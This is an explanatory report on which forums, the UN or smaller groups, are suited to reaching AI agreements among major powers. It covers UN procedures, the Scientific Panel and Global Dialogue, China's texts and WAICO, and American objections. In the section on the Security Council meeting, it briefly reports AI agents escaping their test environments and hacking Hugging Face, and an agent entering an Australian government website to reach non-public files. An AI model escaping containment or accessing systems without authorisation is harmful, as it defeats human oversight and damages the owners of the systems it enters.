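# The United Nations and smaller forums as places for major powers to agree on AI

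## What the UN can decide and what counts as a technical agreement

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) in many forums, and they disagree about which should produce the rules for the most advanced systems. The United Nations (UN) has the widest membership, with 193 states, including the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI. Those two governments also talk to each other directly, and smaller groups of states, government testing bodies and engineers' committees do some of the work. A forum's membership and the number of members who must agree largely determine what kind of text it can produce.

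Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses political scientist John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate under "generalized" principles that set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions. Two states bargaining alone do not need such general principles, because they can trade specific concessions. Natorski also writes that there are many forums on AI, but only a few states take part steadily in the most important ones.

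### How the UN produces a text

Several UN bodies can adopt texts, but their powers differ greatly. Under the United Nations Charter, every member has one vote in the General Assembly. Most questions need a simple majority, while recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and can create new UN bodies, such as an expert panel on AI. It can only make recommendations to states, however, so it cannot require a government to open a laboratory to inspectors.

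The General Assembly's six Main Committees divide most of its agenda by subject and recommend drafts to the full Assembly, according to the UN's *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Diplomats negotiate the wording beforehand in informal meetings. They try to avoid a vote because the Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and governments are more likely to act on wording they accepted than on wording a majority adopted over their objections. Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the UN's *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Consensus means that no state asked for a vote, so one request is enough to prevent it even if the other 192 states accept the text.

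States can join a consensus without accepting the whole text. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, describes states that let a text through and then disown part of it. The United States did this in July 2025, when it dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the final report of a UN working group on digital security. The use of consensus also varies by subject. The Second Committee, which handles economic questions, generally adopts its texts by consensus, while the First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session. An AI resolution about development is therefore more likely to be adopted without a vote than one about weapons.

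The Security Council can make decisions that bind UN members, who agreed in the Charter to carry them out. Once it determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can order measures such as cutting trade or communications. The Council has 15 members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member with doubts can abstain and let a text pass. The Council could in principle impose a rule on advanced AI on most of the world, but it could not bind the United States or China unless that country chose not to veto the rule.

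States can also negotiate a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. Arms control negotiations usually run on consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no participating state objects. The rules of the Conference on Disarmament (2003), a Geneva forum of 65 states, require consensus and also let the Conference set up technical groups and groups of government experts. Even so, by Ebo and Prizeman's account, it has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. They add that the consensus rule makes opposition hard to measure, because states with similar doubts can stay silent while one delegation objects.

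A current case is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-linked treaty whose parties discuss autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to work out an instrument on such weapons by 2028. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that they left open whether it will be legally binding because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

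Supporters of a blocked treaty can get round the rule by taking the text to the General Assembly for a vote. They did this with the nuclear test ban in 1996, over India's opposition, and with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had objected at the negotiating conference. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. But objectors can still stay out of a treaty adopted this way. When states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 under rules that allowed voting, 122 voted for it and none of the nuclear-armed states took part. Voting works fairly well when the objectors are marginal to the problem, but with AI the most likely objectors include the states whose companies build the systems.

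The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's specialised agency for digital technologies, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members. Its committees write technical standards called Recommendations. Under one ITU approval procedure, a study group first agrees that a draft is mature enough, and member states and other members then normally have four weeks to comment. The standards are not binding, but the ITU reports that operators generally follow them, partly because networks that follow them can connect to one another.

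The agency also manages the world's radio frequencies and satellite orbits under a treaty, the Radio Regulations. A 12-member board approves the rules for applying the treaty and hears appeals in disputes. States elected both an American and a Chinese member to the board at a conference in Doha in November 2026, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The UN can therefore handle technical rules, but it is less clear how far this example applies to AI safety. A country that ignores the frequency rules risks interference on its own networks, whereas one that ignores a limit on AI development may get ahead. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reported that 179 states at the Doha conference agreed to support the development of international AI standards. Their agreed priority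 covered secure and interoperable AI, better communications networks and help for developing countries.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

The UN's present work on AI dates from September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The *Global Digital Compact* sets out shared aims and commitments on digital technology, including human oversight, human rights and narrower gaps between rich and poor countries. Its opening text limits it to "the non-military domain". In it, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments on the subject. The Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote after declining to consider a Russian amendment. Russia had said it would distance itself from the consensus if the Assembly did not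 take up the amendment.

Diplomats in New York began negotiating the terms for the two promised bodies in January 2025 and worked through successive drafts. The June draft made the limit to non-military uses explicit, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted the final terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. They are set out in full in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), cited as resolution 79/325.

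The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. Secretary-General António Guterres said at a United Nations press conference in February 2026 that there had been more than 2,600 applications. The members synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one summary report a year, and may also produce shorter thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Scientific Panel can therefore describe a danger and weigh the evidence for it, but it has no mandate to recommend a limit, test companies' models or demand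 their data. It launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, open to every member state. It lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. Its agenda under the resolution includes safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software, and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Much of it concerns capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. In written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue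 opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

Each meeting produces a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, which delegations do not negotiate line by line. The closest thing to a negotiation in the resolution is planned for 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Those will inform a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

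Neither body has a budget of its own. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to staff both "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. A journalist at the February press conference asked how an organisation short of cash would manage that, and Guterres replied that funding could surely be found for a purpose of such global interest.

### One concern, written two ways

Suppose that an AI agent, a program that acts on other computers without a person approving each step, breaks into the systems of a hospital in another country. A government that wants to prevent a repetition could propose a norm, meaning a shared statement of how states should behave, usually short, general and without a way to check compliance:

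> States should not allow AI agents under their jurisdiction to break into the computer systems of hospitals in other countries.

Or it could propose a technical agreement, one that fixes measurable terms. With invented figures, the core of such a text might run as follows:

1. Definition: a "break-in" is any access that the hospital has not authorised, including access with a stolen password.
2. Threshold: states report a break-in if it interrupts patient care for more than 30 minutes or exposes the records of more than 500 people.
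3. Who reports: the company running the agent informs its own government, which informs the hospital's government.
4. Deadline: the first notice goes out within 24 hours of the company suspecting a break-in, and a full account follows within 30 days.
5. Data shared: the notice names the model and its version, and includes the agent's instructions and a log of its actions.
6. Checking: the hospital's government may ask for the original logs, and experts from both countries examine them together.

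Hardly any government would speak against the norm, but every line of the technical text gives somebody a reason to object. A company may run a model that another firm built, on servers in a third country, and each will want one of the others to be responsible for reporting. If the 24 hours start when an incident is suspected, there will be false alarms, but if they start when it is proven, a company can delay. The logs could reveal trade secrets or the methods of an intelligence service. The sixth item is the hardest because it requires a government to let foreign experts examine evidence about its own firms. This is verification, which lets parties check that others are keeping the other five parts of the agreement instead of taking their word for it.

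A norm against attacking hospitals is still useful. A foreign ministry can cite it immediately after an incident, and a government that has endorsed it will find it awkward to claim that hospitals are legitimate targets. The norm also stays current longer than a technical agreement, which needs a procedure for amending its AI definitions and thresholds because they go out of date quickly.

Whether a text is technical is separate from whether it is binding. The UN Charter requires every member to refrain from the threat or use of force against another state, a binding rule that contains nothing measurable. The ITU's Recommendations are technical standards but are not binding. The Radio Regulations are both technical and binding, and the Global Digital Compact is neither. Much of the argument over the UN confuses these two properties by assuming that a legally binding treaty on AI would also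 be precise.

### The alternatives and the three positions

Outside the UN, governments have four main kinds of venue:

- Two-power talks involve only the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 on a line of communication for AI incidents.
- Minilateral groups bring together a small number of states chosen for their importance to the problem.
- Networks of safety institutes link the government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
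- Standards bodies are organisations in which engineers and officials write specifications and test methods; the ITU is one inside the UN, and others are independent of it.

Some governments and scholars want the UN to have the central role in AI agreements. They argue that AI will affect every country and that those left out of a small group won't see its rules as legitimate. The best evidence for their view would be a UN body that wrote verifiable terms and got both the United States and China to accept them.

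Opponents of a UN role want national governments, and the coalitions those governments choose, to keep control of AI policy. Their case weakens if UN texts change what the major powers do, or if those powers keep returning to the UN for something they cannot get elsewhere.

The most common view is that the UN is good for dialogue and shared principles, partly because China takes part fully, but bad for negotiating the detailed terms that rivals would need, which belong in smaller groups. This view assumes that UN forums cannot write detailed security rules and that smaller groups can. Either assumption could be wrong. The second gets less scrutiny, but a government that refuses inspections in a forum of 193 states may refuse them just as firmly in bilateral talks.

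## The case for putting the UN at the centre

China's government has argued for a central UN role in its main policy texts on AI since 2023. The G77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks at the UN jointly with China, also wants this, although its members care most about getting access to the technology. Guterres made a central UN role a theme of his last year as Secretary-General. Some researchers in China and Europe have also come to support it by studying the risks of AI.

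### Equal standing and the 118 states

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies could not govern a technology that will shape everyone's future, and that every nation needs a seat at the table (*Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*). China had put the point more sharply at the UN in September 2025, warning that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, asked the Global Dialogue to take real steps to address the gaps in infrastructure and skills.

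The UN's Scientific Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about a tenth for all other countries (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A government without supercomputers or AI companies is unlikely to be invited to a minilateral group, but its vote in the General Assembly counts as much as China's.

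In 2023, Guterres appointed a group of experts to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven leading AI governance initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none of them.

How much this shows depends on the choice of the seven:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies
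- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention
- the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain
- the ministerial declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024

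The Advisory Body's list included only initiatives from outside the UN. It left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which passed without a vote in March 2024. Including that resolution would have reduced the count of 118 excluded states to about zero. The figure measures exclusion from the smaller forums, which is a fair thing to measure, but it does not show that 118 states had no part in any international text on AI.

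The Advisory Body also found that only seven states were party to all seven initiatives. No more than seven could have been, because the sample included a G7 initiative and the G7 has only seven member states. Another 68 states were party to some initiatives but not others. Accounts of the finding tend to omit these 68. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes seven states as taking part and 118 as left out, which accounts for only 125 of the 193 UN member states.

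Some of the absent countries chose not to take part, since the OECD lets non-members sign up to its principles. China, which belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley declaration, is not one of the 118, so the finding supports the G77's complaint better than China's.

### Risks that cross borders

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN-centred framework for AI safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. They argue that because data, algorithms and large AI models move across borders, no country can escape the risks or contain them through its own regulation alone.

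Their figures are weaker than their argument. They cite a count by the EU's cybersecurity agency of 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322 (about 3%) affected more than one member state. The count covers cyberattacks in general, whether or not AI played a part. They also cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD database behind these figures draws on news reports, so some of the rise probably reflects growing press attention.

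Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people in any country can download, run and modify it, and usually only their own government can police them. A rule about what users may do with AI therefore needs almost every state to take part, but a rule about how companies train and test their most advanced models needs the states where those companies work, which at present mostly means two. Companies could later move their data centres to countries outside such an agreement, which is a reason to add signatories eventually but not to have all 193 states negotiate the first version.

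### Whether other states would follow the rules

States may also resist rules that they had no part in writing. Political scientists call this a problem of legitimacy, the belief that whoever made a rule had the right to make it. A government will often comply with a rule it considers legitimate without much pressure, but it will look for ways round a rule it sees as a rival's tool. Because there is no world police force, the makers of that rule then have to keep putting resources into enforcing it.

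Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer export controls as evidence. They argue that attempts to restrict the spread of AI technology have not worked well and may erode the technical lead of the countries that impose them. They add that the hostility makes other states less willing to cooperate on safety. Their argument has some support, as Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite American limits on chip sales. But the United States designed those limits partly to hold China back, and China would object to them whichever forum had produced them. A safety rule that put the same burden on both countries would be a fairer test of whether procedure matters.

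States and companies sometimes follow rules they did not write. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign firms that want to sell in Europe, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites the Act as an example of standards that other countries could adopt. Access to a rich market can thus bring some of the compliance that legitimacy is supposed to bring. It has less influence on a government that can do without the market or sees the rule as a threat to its security.

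The legitimacy argument works best for rules that depend on many governments doing similar things. At the Geneva meeting of the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested that groups of countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. As Chatham House describes it, this would include:

- shared terminology
- comparable classes of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that different national systems can exchange
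- test methods that work in several languages

These terms are technical and modest, and Chatham House thinks governments could agree on them even as geopolitical tension grows. It also concedes that the process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. Other countries would benefit most, because they could avoid choosing between incompatible sets of rules.

### A forum that outlasts a quarrel

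Talks between two governments can stop as soon as relations worsen, while a UN meeting remains scheduled. The United States was absent when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, but ten months later a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at its first full session in Geneva. The United States could return without conceding anything or asking China for a new meeting.

Another argument for the UN is that the General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, so Guterres's successor cannot abolish it alone. Chatham House warns, however, that a new Secretary-General could give it a low priority.

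Yet this argument depends on the Dialogue lasting, which is not assured. In a private discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some policy experts pointed out that the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly renews the mandate, the Dialogue could end while relations between Washington and Beijing are still poor.

A forum can also keep meeting without producing anything, as the Conference on Disarmament has. The experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving downloadable models. If they are right, the UN can keep the two governments talking when relations are bad, but an agreement has to wait until relations improve.

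### China's texts from 2023 to 2026

China set out its position in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. China called for equal rights and opportunities for all countries in AI, a stronger voice for developing countries, and testing of AI systems according to their level of risk. It objected to exclusive groups and to barriers in the AI supply chain. It also backed discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI.

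The next main text was the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in Shanghai in July 2025. Its opening links the plan to the commitments in the Global Digital Compact, and CSIS reads the plan as treating the UN as the main venue for AI governance. Three days earlier, the United States had issued its own AI Action Plan, which listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a goal.

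A year later Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He wanted countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards and to keep AI under human control at all times. He asked them to recognise the "important role" of the UN, which is milder than calling that role central.

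The stronger wording returned in October 2026 in the "Xiong'an Vision", a non-binding document from a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted nearly 400 participants from more than 90 countries and international organisations, according to Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026). The Vision covers AI among many other subjects, including trade, finance, climate and space. El Destape's *El Foro de Xiong’an y la nueva gobernanza global que propone China* describes it as giving the UN a central place in writing the rules for AI, with all countries taking part, open technology and human control.

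Across these three years, China has been fairly consistent about who should take part but much vaguer about what they should agree on. The 2023 Initiative calls for testing by level of risk but doesn't specify the levels or the tests. In his 2026 speech, Xi mentioned early warning and emergency response systems, but he proposed no duty to report incidents to anyone abroad and no way for countries to check each other's claims.

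In September 2026, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration at the UN that called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release. The signatories also raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to Mills, China declined to sign, as did the United States and the United Kingdom. China might still accept such a body if it had helped to design it. But this evidence suggests that the governments that want the UN to have real powers over AI are mostly those of smaller countries, and that China supports a UN that sets principles and shares out benefits.

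### What China gains at the UN

China has a numerical advantage in the General Assembly because the G77's members make up more than two-thirds of the UN, enough to pass any resolution if they vote together. China courts them with practical offers. In his July 2026 speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. The G77's support has limits, though. A Russian draft on AI won only 79 votes in a committee in November 2026, with 57 against.

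China also benefits from sovereign equality, the principle that every state has the same legal standing and may run its own affairs. The principle gives small states a voice, but it also gives any government an argument against outside inspection. CSIS found that many governments stressed sovereignty when discussing the new UN bodies and wanted states to shape the Scientific Panel, while many Western governments preferred a process led by independent experts. Governments that stress sovereignty in this way will probably find verification hard to accept.

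The UN also gives China an audience for its complaints about export controls. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "high fences around a small yard", a play on the American phrase for tight controls on a few key technologies. Xi made the same complaint in 2026 when he called for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept". In bilateral talks, the United States could ask for something in return for relaxing its controls, but at the UN, China can present the controls as an injustice to developing countries generally, many of which have their own reasons to agree.

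CSIS concludes that China sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and win goodwill. That is probably correct, but it doesn't refute the arguments for a UN role. The G77's members would lack computing power even if China had no interest in the matter, and CSIS notes that most Western states also supported the Global Dialogue.

### China's own organisation

China has built an AI organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

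The founders included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the larger countries on the full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and Russia's government accepted the agreement later the same month.

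The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU member has signed. In October 2026 China invited the European Commission to join the group, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. By then the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

China answers the charge of rivalry by saying that WAICO will help carry out what the UN has already agreed. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency, lists three areas of work. WAICO will put capacity-building first, match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role and the Global Digital Compact. Members remain free to work with others, and joining places no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Guterres seemed content with this. He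 attended the signing ceremony and the next day called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

Critics make two charges against WAICO that are in tension. The first is that it is mostly for show. Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it an exercise in optics with no clear commitments, and said that China has done more for poorer countries by releasing open models. They also said that few African states had joined. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that 10 of the 29 founders are African, although those 10 are a minority of Africa's 54 countries.

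The other charge is that WAICO is a serious bid for power. Tanner and colleagues themselves write of an "alternative institutional structure", and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China is using it to try to lead the drafting of international AI rules. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised it as a potential leading institution in shaping global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A body with that ambition would be hard to describe as a helper of the UN.

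WAICO's tasks give the critics some support. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of communications authorities in Russia and neighbouring countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These tasks overlap with the ITU's standards work and the agenda of the Global Dialogue. The duplication does little harm in training and equipment, because poorer countries can use help from several sources, but it matters more in standards, where two bodies can issue conflicting texts.

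WAICO also lacks the advantages claimed for a universal forum. Its 38 signatories leave out 155 UN members, more than the 118 in the Advisory Body's count, although China says that others are welcome to join. The United States has not signed, so the two leading AI developers cannot reach agreements there. In 2023 China backed discussions on a new institution within the UN framework, but it then founded its own, with headquarters in Shanghai and the Chinese government as the treaty's depositary.

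China can sincerely want both the UN and WAICO. The UN gives China's principles the widest endorsement, and WAICO lets China work out projects and standards with friendly governments and without American objections. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August 2026, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, so it has little record to judge. If its members take their first draft standards to the ITU, where American companies and officials can contest them, China's account will look right. If they adopt the drafts among themselves and build their systems to match, WAICO will have taken over work that China says belongs at the UN.

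## The case against a UN role in governing AI

American officials have made the case against a UN role more openly than anyone else, often at the UN itself. In speeches, they argue that AI policy belongs to elected national governments, that authoritarian states have too much influence at the UN, that the UN moves too slowly, and that it lacks money and any means of enforcement.

### What American officials told the UN

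Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. He said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The sources differ on his next words. The transcript, made with speech-recognition software, continues "in global governance of AI", as does the press summary in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. CSIS reports that he rejected "centralized control and global governance". If the transcript and press summary are right, he might have accepted a looser kind of global governance.

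Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as Common Dreams reported. In the same speech, he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

President Donald Trump made the argument to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, in a passage that the conservative site RedState quotes at length in *Trump* (2026). He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, that whoever wins AI wins, and that his country was ahead of China "by a lot". He promised to encourage the technology while the Justice Department watched it closely. He also renamed it "super intelligence", which is why later American statements use that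 term for AI in general.

The next day, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting of ministers on AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic addressed the Council, as did Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel.

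Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to create new global structures. He said the United States supports international dialogue on new technologies, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share good practice so that countries could build their own capacity.

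China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. He called for a global governance system based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency response measures, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted talks based on consensus but said each state should decide its own controls on AI, Xinhua reported. On that point, Russia was closer to the United States than to China.

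### Sovereignty and the American lead

Kratsios based his argument on democracy. He told the Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and advised other countries to do the same, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Voters who dislike a national AI law can replace the people who wrote it, but they cannot replace a UN committee.

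Trump's argument was about winning. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would lose more from a cap than any other country. Most governments voting on a cap in the General Assembly would have nothing to give up.

Any state can make the democratic argument, but only the country leading in AI can make Trump's, and the two can conflict. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as a way to "real AI sovereignty" and offers allies American technology to achieve it. A country that runs its public services on American chips and models may benefit greatly, but it depends on Washington continuing to allow the exports.

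The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the American charge that the UN was getting into regulation "a misrepresentation" and said that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Gill is right about the UN's present powers, because the General Assembly has no binding authority and the United States has a veto in the Security Council. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests that he is more worried about what today's discussions could become. That worry has some basis, since 22 countries have raised the idea of an AI oversight body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. But such a body could not inspect American companies unless the United States agreed to it.

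National control also does little against harm that starts abroad. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a newsletter article on the 2025 speech, gives the example of a pandemic caused by a bioweapon that someone in another country made with AI's help. A real case in 2026 involved an American company. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia's parliament can pass laws for Australians, but OpenAI is in California. If sovereignty means that a people decides what AI may do on its own territory, Australia needs the United States' cooperation, which a treaty between the two countries could provide without the UN.

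The company heads who spoke to the Council also wanted more cooperation than Kratsios did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for systems to report incidents quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models. These companies account for much of the lead that Trump wants to protect, so their requests weaken the claim that any international rule would give it up. They may have their own motives, since large companies can afford to comply with testing rules more easily than small competitors can. The UN also would not have to run the international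 cooperation they asked for.

### Influence by authoritarian states

Capture happens when a group gains enough influence over a rule-making body to shape the rules for the group's own benefit. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned of this. According to CSIS, the plan criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and raised concerns about the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over them.

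The sceptics have good evidence from the 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. China worked with the G77 to promote strict sovereignty and a leading role for governments, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). Western governments preferred to share decisions with companies, engineers, academics and campaigners, as they do in running the internet. A coalition of civil society groups warned that China was using the talks to advance a digital world under state control, according to Lynch's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (2024). Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Lynch that an early draft replaced the usual UN description of the internet, "open, global and interoperable", with "free, universal and secure", a phrase China often uses. However, the Compact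 that the Assembly adopted calls for an internet that is "open, global, interoperable, stable and secure".

A more recent example is the Russian draft on AI that a General Assembly committee adopted by 79 votes to 57 in November 2026. Russia wrote it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, all of which have authoritarian governments. It encourages wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies or states monopolising the technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told RIA Novosti that the draft appealed to states that want to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations.

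Sceptics can fairly point out that five authoritarian governments got a UN committee to adopt their text over Western opposition. But 114 of the UN's 193 members did not vote for it, including 42 that abstained. The text also calls for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and it excludes military uses. Even if the full Assembly adopts it, it will only be a recommendation, so authoritarian states would still be far from controlling what American companies build.

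Russia makes a similar complaint about the Security Council, so each side fears that its opponents will control the body where they have more votes. In the 2025 United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate questions whether AI in general falls within the Council's mandate and objects to the "unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" among its 15 members.

The capture argument is also a reason for the United States to take part. An absent delegation cannot remove a phrase from a draft or gather votes against it, and CSIS warned in 2025 that American disengagement was leaving a leadership gap that China appeared ready to fill. A sceptic could answer that taking part gives legitimacy to texts the United States cannot control. But staying away would make those texts less valuable only if other governments also lost interest, and so far they have not. The Center on International Cooperation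 notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

### Slowness

International bodies that work by consensus cannot keep up with fast-changing technology or respond in time to an unforeseen crisis, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, observed that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

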